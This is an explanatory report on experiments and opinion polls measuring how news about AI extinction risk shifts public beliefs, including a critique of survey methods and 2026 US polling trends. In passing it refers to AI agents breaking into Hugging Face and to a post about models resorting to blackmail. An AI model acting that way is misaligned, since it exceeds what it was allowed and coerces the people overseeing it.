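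Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads what. If a computer randomly assigns 2,000 people to read either an alarming article or nothing, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Any later difference in their answers must come from the article or from chance, and the part due to chance shrinks as the groups grow.

### Headlines about extinction

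In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

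Participants in three of the four groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

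People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, which the researchers also used in June, the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and could have been due to chance once they corrected for the number of tests. They made that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by luck even if none were true.

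The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, but a reader could think that AI might be able to wipe out humanity without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The clearest effect they report is still on capability, so their headlines probably did more to make a catastrophe seem possible than probable.

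### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics often argue that existential warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If so, people who had just read about extinction should have been less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than the control group. The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
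|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests.

The only result that remained significant after the correction was a slight rise in concern, which counts against the critics' view. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports their view, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). The fall disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again with a larger sample, although it is plausible that a biased hiring tool would look less serious next to the end of humanity. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

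The article's title is more definite than these mixed results. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Many critics worry more about institutions, which the experiments did not test, than about individual readers. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so they have to choose among dangers, whereas a participant can give every danger the highest rating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the finding about individuals and treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

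*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the institutional argument step by step. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from current harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then led to more warnings. It also questions whether extra investment must distract from current harms.

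For news coverage, displacement must have been small until late 2024, because so few articles mentioned existential risk. It may have been larger in September 2026, because the BBC put forecasts of extinction ahead of the report about Anthropic's withheld model.

### Longer articles

Full articles seem to change opinions more than headlines do. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read a made-up news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, a similar one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The risk article covered the same subjects as the benefits article, such as health care, jobs and schools, and did not focus on extinction.

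| Outcome (seven-point scales) | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear change | −0.22 |

The alarming article had about twice the effect of the reassuring one on expectations and nearly three times the effect on support for development. This could mean that bad news about AI is more persuasive than good news, but the researchers tested only one article of each kind, and the alarming one may have been a better article.

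The sample is also flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This left 1,330 people in the control group, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two. If hurried respondents think differently about AI, removing them from only two of the three groups partly undid the random assignment.

Palm and her colleagues contrasted their results with a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which used single-sentence messages. Among people who read no message, 58% supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". The two experiments' results may differ because of the length of the text or the years between them.

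Experiments that vary the emotional tone of a warning suggest that frightening people is a good way to raise perceived risk but not always the best way to win support for a remedy. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna described an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article.

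All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, although the difference between it and the others could have been due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and readers of the hopeful one were more inclined to think regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

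Johanna warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so the differences could be due to something other than fear or hope. Reporters decide whether to mention possible remedies, though they do not usually choose a tone to win support for a policy. If the result holds, a story that explains what could be done might produce less fear and as much support for action.

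In an experiment with 862 people in Germany, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, a news-style article that stressed progress increased readers' trust in AI.

### Arguments and counterarguments

News stories usually quote someone who disagrees, but most experiments omit the opposing view. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a rough idea of how much a counterargument could matter. Over four rounds, the group asked roughly 570 people to estimate the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each person then read one argument and answered again.

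In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the main round of 500 people, where 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3.

AI Impacts wrote this figure as "1.3%", but it must mean percentage points, because it is a change in a stated probability. A rise of 1.3 points takes the average estimate from 24% to 25.3%, while a relative increase of 1.3% would have raised it only to 24.3%.

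The difference between the rounds suggests that balanced reporting could cancel much of a warning's effect, or even reverse it. However, AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and 40 people is a very small sample.

One of the eleven arguments in the test was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only discussed AI's contribution to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Participants had probably never put a number on human extinction before. They seem to have been partly guessing, and their estimates often changed when they were asked again.

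### Studies without a comparison group

Some researchers don't use a comparison group and instead ask the same people the same questions before and after they read or watch something. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, did this in December 2022 with 500 Americans and Dutch people, who each saw one of ten news articles or videos about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

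The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven real news items. Average estimates rose after every item, by about four to 11 points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from zero to ten.

These are pre/post studies, and respondents' guesses about what the researcher wants can inflate their results. Suppose that 100 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average, then read an article about a failed test at the fictional company Halden. The article changes nobody's mind. But 40 of them notice that the survey is repeating its question, guess that the researcher expects a higher answer, and add ten points to be helpful. The average rises to 14%:

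10 + (40 × 10) ÷ 100 = 14

The researcher would report that the article raised perceived risk by four percentage points. If another 100 people had read an irrelevant article presented as a warning about AI, and 40 of them had made the same guess, their average would also have risen to 14%. The difference between the groups would then correctly have been zero. A comparison group that reads nothing works less well because its members get no hint about which way to change their estimates. The music decoy in the AI Impacts study was useful because it gave readers the same hint as the real arguments.

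*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* contains an example of how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Some groups read neutral texts with human-sounding or plainer wording, which differed little in their effects. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet that combined a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's June 2025 post about models that resort to blackmail.

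| Change after reading (five-point scales) | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| View of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

In the last row, agreement with the statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, including the neutral ones, probably because the researchers used different statements before and after. The earlier statements included the mild claim that people may rely too much on AI, while the later ones included the claim that humans might be unable to turn it off. Readers of the Doomsday packet ended up more worried about control than the other readers, so the drop is not evidence that the frightening texts reduced this fear. In the other two rows, comparison with the other readers shows that the before-and-after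 figures slightly understate the packet's effect.

The Existential Risk Observatory's measure also counted only increases. The Observatory asked people to list the most likely causes of human extinction and counted a news item as effective if they moved AI higher afterward. If they moved it lower, the Observatory recorded no effect. If 30 of 100 people had moved AI up at random and another 30 had moved it down, the Observatory would have reported that 30% became more aware of the risk. The reported averages were 40% in the first study and between about 30% and 52% for the items in the second, and some of that is likely to be noise.

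*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a much longer exposure. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered questions both before and after the event, including one that asked them to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

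The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This may exaggerate the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move by a whole range at a time. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer as before. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that people might have felt pressure to report a higher risk after an hour with the author.

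The most useful result is the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject.

| Previous familiarity with the argument | People | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | −4 |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so their average means little. But people who knew the argument well moved less than newcomers, which suggests that listeners weren't all just being polite to the speaker. Politeness is still a possible explanation, because experienced listeners might find it easier to resist social pressure. The result is also consistent with the idea that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it.

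An even weaker method is to ask people how much their views have changed. In a small pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article. People asked this right after reading a warning can easily tell what answer the questioner hopes to hear.

### Which warnings people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times in all. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last of the six themes. These rankings measure how compelling people found the messages, not whether the messages changed their beliefs.

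Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a poor way to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Their evidence shows which messages people preferred, but not what anyone believed or did afterwards. A forced ranking always puts something last, so existential risk could have finished at the bottom whether all 18 messages persuaded every reader or none persuaded anyone.

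Choosing a message also doesn't mean someone would sign a petition. In the group's discussions with members of the public, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, since they thought it was up to them to retrain. Still, the ranking agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. It also suggests that the most alarming story may not be the one readers will act on.

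### Who gives the warning

Much of the coverage in September 2026 depended on whether the speaker was a departing researcher, a senior employee or a chief executive. An experiment can measure the speaker's effect by attributing the same warning to different people and randomly assigning readers to each version. Zhang (2026) used this design with 635 Chinese adults in the data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* They saw a mock social media post about an AI risk from an AI, a scientist, the government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet or a popular science commentator. The published description of the data covers the design but not the results. In an online experiment about AI's environmental effects, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

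Less direct evidence suggests that an expert's authority can fail to persuade. In the AI Impacts study, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts consider realistic. A commenter suggested that this figure had lowered people's estimates, since their initial estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. If that is right, Hubinger's "more than 10%" could have alarmed readers who had assumed the risk was close to zero and reassured some who had assumed it was higher.

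Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compared warnings from executives with an incident. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in July and August in which people reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules. The July script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups.

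Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result is still plausible, because listeners who distrust Altman can discount his opinion, but the break-in happened regardless of what they think of him. In July, participants also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so those policies may not lose support if a warning fails to frighten people.

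The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence, because items from *The Economist* and CNN mostly had larger effects than those from Fox News. But the items also differed in content, which must have mattered as well as the outlet. Two articles from the same magazine, *Time*, were among the items with the largest and smallest changes in average estimates, with one raising them by 11 points and the other by about four.

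### How long the effects last

All these studies of AI risk messages measured beliefs within the same session, so the best evidence on how long the effects last comes from research on other topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The conversations were also considerably more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so a news article might have a smaller effect to begin with.

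Persuasive effects shrink over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with its participants in September 2026. The effect of the conversations with AI was still detectable, at 14% of its original size, but the effect of the human persuaders no longer was.

If the effect of news about AI risk fades at a similar rate, a story that raised a reader's estimate by six points would leave it a little over two points higher after a month and less than one point higher after several months. The effect might fade more slowly, because new incidents keep reminding readers of old ones. It might also fade faster, because people in these studies took part in a conversation rather than just reading a page.

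### One reading and months of news

Outside a survey, readers can skip the article. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters for chatbots, rather than news, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a specially built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

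Eight weeks of occasional persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot, the occasional persuasion would shift the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the first group never encountered the subject at all, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage it. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on everyone else was:

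0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057

That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only a small part of the gap. A passing remark seems much less persuasive than a discussion people have agreed to have. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week.

News about AI risk probably falls somewhere between the two. A headline about extinction is much less subtle than the chatbot's remarks, and a large story can reach people who were not looking for it. But exposure is easy to overestimate. Most people in the focus groups that Engagious held in August 2026 had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, weeks after newspapers on several continents had reported it. If one person in five reads a story that raises estimates by six points, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average for the whole population will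 have risen by only about half a point:

6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

Months of coverage could add up to more than this, since people see many stories and discuss them with others. They also see articles about AI's benefits and quotations from sceptics, which have the opposite effect. Experiments may understate the effect of past coverage, because by 2026 control groups had already seen years of stories about AI, and an experiment measures only the effect of one more. Members of the Harvard audience changed their views less if they already knew the argument, and the results would not have shown its earlier influence on them.

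A single alarming text usually makes readers somewhat more worried in the short term, by a few percentage points or a fraction of a point on a rating scale. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, and it probably shrinks considerably within months. To measure the influence of news coverage itself, researchers would need to adapt the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues. They could give randomly chosen people subscriptions or alerts from outlets that cover AI heavily, let them ignore what they liked, and ask about their beliefs every few weeks for most of a year.

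## What opinion polls show before and after the 2026 stories

Pollsters question a cross-section of the population, whose members have read whatever they liked for months. Polls can therefore show whether opinion changed while the 2026 stories were appearing, but they are much worse at showing why, because pollsters don't control what people read. Experimenters do, but usually for only a few minutes. All the polls below are American.

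### Questions that pollsters repeated

The most useful polls repeat a question word for word, so that changes in the answers cannot be due to changes in wording. Our World in Data, a research publication, has pointed out that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare.

The Pew Research Center, which has one of the longer polling series, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has hardly changed since. It was 50% in 2025 and 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, which ended on 28 June 2026.

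That stability conceals large movements in opposite directions.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The bottom row alone could give the impression that nobody's opinion had changed.

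Other series have been less steady. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% when Quinnipiac asked again from 24 to 27 September, about two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

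### Testing a two-point change

Pollsters interview a sample, so two polls would give slightly different results even if nobody's opinion had changed. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March and 1,202 in September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) for the later figure. If both had been simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be:

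1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,397 + 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 1,202) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The true margin is larger. Pollsters give some answers more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. Quinnipiac allowed for this in the margin it published for March, 3.3 points. Its September margin was 3.5 points, which is also wider than the sample size alone would give. Combining the two gives:

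√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

The two-point fall is well within either margin. Opinion may still have changed, because the September result is compatible with anything from a fall of almost seven points to a rise of almost three. Quinnipiac would have needed about 19,000 people in each poll, even with simple random samples, for a one-point change to exceed the margin of error. If months of coverage moved the whole population by only a point or so, as some of the experiments suggest, an ordinary poll would not detect it.

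The same polls can detect larger changes. Opposition to an AI data centre in one's community rose from 65% to 72% between the two Quinnipiac polls, which is more than chance would easily explain. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a stricter comparison, because most of its respondents answered in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

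These surveys were poorly timed for studying the July incident. Pew finished interviewing more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Annenberg finished two days before OpenAI said it was responsible. By the time Quinnipiac polled again in late September, people could also have read the August reports, Coxon's warning and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Even a clear change in Quinnipiac's figures could not have shown which of these affected opinion.

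### Worry about extinction since 2023

General questions about AI in daily life may miss a change in how people see its most extreme risk. YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a smaller poll in November 2023, according to YouGov (2023). By late 2024, it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reported. News coverage of AI continued during this period, so concern does not necessarily rise with each month of coverage.

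YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which appeared in September 2026, compares the latest answers with those from 2023. Concern among liberals had risen from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it was 44%, compared with 45% before. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, the national figure would have risen by about five points:

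0.25 × (61 − 42) ≈ 4.8

The rise since the low point in 2024 could be larger. But comparing 2023 with 2026 cannot show when liberals became more worried, so it is weak evidence that the stories of summer and autumn 2026 caused the increase.

In March 2026, 41% of respondents to a similar YouGov question were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Adding this figure to the AI series would show a five-point rise since 2024, but the comparison would be misleading because some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

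The AI question also measures worry rather than estimated probability. News coverage that made someone picture the catastrophe more vividly could change their answer even if they still thought extinction extremely unlikely.

### How wording changes the result

In 2026 polls, belief in an AI catastrophe ranged from about a quarter to almost three-quarters of the public. The lowest figure came from a poll by the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The figure from a Public First poll for Politico was much higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

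| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

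Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain most of the apparent increase in fear of extinction, which nearly triples in four months across these polls. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would hardly call it likely, but could reasonably call it a moderate risk, and could be somewhat concerned about a much smaller risk. Quinnipiac's question was especially easy to agree with because it asked about systems that could "potentially" threaten survival.

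Separating the answers in the Politico poll allows a fairer comparison with The Argument's. In the Politico poll, 17% said it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. (These add up to 63%, a little less than the reported two-thirds.) The first two groups total 37%, which is ten points above The Argument's 27%, while the reported two-thirds is almost 40 points above it. Even the narrower comparison tends to overstate any rise, because some people who see a "significant" risk would not say that extinction is likely.

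The polls also covered different populations, but this cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose that two-thirds of adults are registered voters, that 27% of them see at least a moderate risk, and that every single other adult does too. The figure for all adults would still be only 51%:

(2/3 × 27%) + (1/3 × 100%) ≈ 51%

The remaining difference could come from wording, a real change in opinion between June and September, or the ways the firms found their respondents. Pollsters could measure the effect of wording by randomly giving each version of the question to half of their respondents on the same days. Without such a test, the best check is to compare polls taken close together. Politico's and Quinnipiac's were less than two weeks apart, and the share of respondents who gave an alarmed answer still differed by about ten points.

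Leaving out a middle option can create an equally misleading trend. In CNN's mid-September poll, three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Pew's figure in June was 52%, but Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. CNN appears to have made people choose, since its reported answers to similar questions add up to 100%. If Pew had made that 37% choose and half had chosen concern, its figure would have been about 70%. If they had split in the same proportion as everyone else, it would have been 85%. CNN's result lies between the two, so opinion need not have changed since June.

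Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer in 2026. This option probably explains much of why 39% said AI does more harm than good in Gallup's poll, compared with 53% to 55% in Quinnipiac's.

Views about what to do also depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News summarised its own poll in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. Many who chose a pause from Politico's two options might have preferred a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

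### How news outlets reported the polls

Some outlets made the results of AI polls sound more alarming than they were. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, but its majority included everyone who saw a "moderate" risk. Public First had asked respondents about risk, not terror, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) made a plainer error about the CNN poll. Its summary said that 90% were more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development, when the figure was about 75%. The 90% probably came from a narrower question in the same poll, in which 88% were concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence. A South Korean outlet had made the same error a day earlier in the headline of 김 (2026), *미국인 10명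 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, which means that nine in 10 Americans feel more worry than hope about AI. The article itself correctly linked the 88% to the question about intelligence.

Reporters can also mislead by leaving out earlier results. Claims Journal reported that opposition to data centres had risen from 65% in March to 72%. It also reported that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, but not that this figure had been 55% in March. Quinnipiac had described the figure as little changed in its release.

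### Worry and priority

Voters can fear something without making it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly. About 2% of voters both prioritised AI and thought extinction was likely, or roughly a third of those who prioritised AI. That group was therefore only a little more likely than other voters to expect extinction, though rounding makes this estimate very rough. Many voters who prioritised AI may have been thinking about jobs, children or electricity bills.

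Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. But the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A voter can name only two issues, and someone who can't afford health care may put that first even if she fears for humanity. People may also doubt that voting would reduce the risk.

In a CNN poll three months later, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said that AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. That figure is not directly comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll, where people had to choose between issues. CNN asked people to rate the importance of one subject, and they could have given the same rating to many others. Its question also covered data centres, which were unpopular for reasons that have little to do with rogue agents.

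The clearest prediction of agenda-setting theory is about salience. Repeating The Argument's question in late September would have been a good test of it. If the share naming AI had risen from 6% to 15% while responses to Quinnipiac's general question stayed flat, that would have strongly supported the theory. The CNN figure is not a substitute for that missing result.

### Trust in the people giving the warnings

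Few Americans trust the AI executives whose warnings and reassurances appear in much of the news. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 3% said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and almost half had none. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Distrust does not necessarily lead people to dismiss the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. If 74% of the public distrusts these leaders and 50% thinks their warnings are sincere, the two groups must overlap by at least 24% of the public:

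74 + 50 − 100 = 24

The figures come from different polls, so the comparison is approximate, but the combination makes sense. Someone may believe an executive is really afraid of his product and trust him less because he keeps building it.

The poll shows that many people agreed with AI leaders, which is a weaker claim than Landymore's conclusion that the public was largely "buying" what they were saying. More than a quarter of voters had already called extinction likely in early June, before the July attack and the September warnings, and some of them may have reached that view through films, other experts or their own reasoning.

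### Party differences

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as "not a polarized issue", based on a broader set of questions put to 2,519 adults in October 2025. Almost half of those adults thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

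The gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider when pollsters count only strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, while 89% and 78% were at least somewhat concerned. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, but the 21-point gap in March makes it unlikely that the September stories created the 24-point gap in YouGov's poll.

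*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll from late September in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. The parties agreed more on what the government should do, with similar shares of each wanting it to make human control of AI a high priority. On the issue of AI, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

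The gap on extinction may exist because people take cues from politicians they support. President Trump has dismissed fears of catastrophe and treats AI as an economic priority, which gives his supporters a reason to worry less and his opponents a reason to worry more. This explanation fits the YouGov results better than one based on differences in news coverage. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, right-leaning American outlets gave extinction more attention than left-leaning ones. If readers' fears followed the amount of coverage in their preferred outlets, conservatives should have become more worried. However, that sample ended in October 2024, and an outlet can mention extinction to mock the idea.

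Party cues can't fully explain how people see AI risk. In Public First's polling, Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to say AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk despite the president's dismissals.

### Why general attitudes stayed flat

The simplest explanation for why general attitudes held steady while fear of extinction grew is that the questions concern different things. Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives. A woman who read about the Hugging Face attack might decide that AI was more likely to kill her grandchildren but still expect it to help her with her work next week, so her answer to Quinnipiac might not change. The flat result is therefore better evidence that there was no broad change of mood than that the coverage had no effect.

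Attitudes may also have had less room to worsen by then. Quinnipiac recorded its large increase in pessimism between April 2025 and March 2026, before any of the summer's incidents. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In Pew's polls, it rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Job fears therefore rose at about the same time as pessimism, and rose more in the age group whose attitudes changed most.

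The fears could still come partly from the news. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs appeared in May 2025, a month after the first of those Quinnipiac polls, and he repeated it on television in November. In March 2026, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, less than half the share who expected fewer jobs overall. People who think a danger threatens others more than themselves may have learned about it from something other than personal experience. But the gap could also arise because people tend to be optimistic about their own prospects, or because some workers have watched a colleague or a child struggle to find work.

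Personal use has probably affected opinion too, but the evidence is mixed. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This might mean that using AI reassures people, or that people who dislike it avoid it. But the public as a whole did not become more positive as use spread. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points.

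It is even harder to separate the effect of the July attack from that of the news about it. Two months later, despite the headlines, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Without an earlier result for the same question, nobody can tell whether the 33% had risen since June. The attack could also have had little effect on most people, however journalists covered it, because they had never heard of the company.

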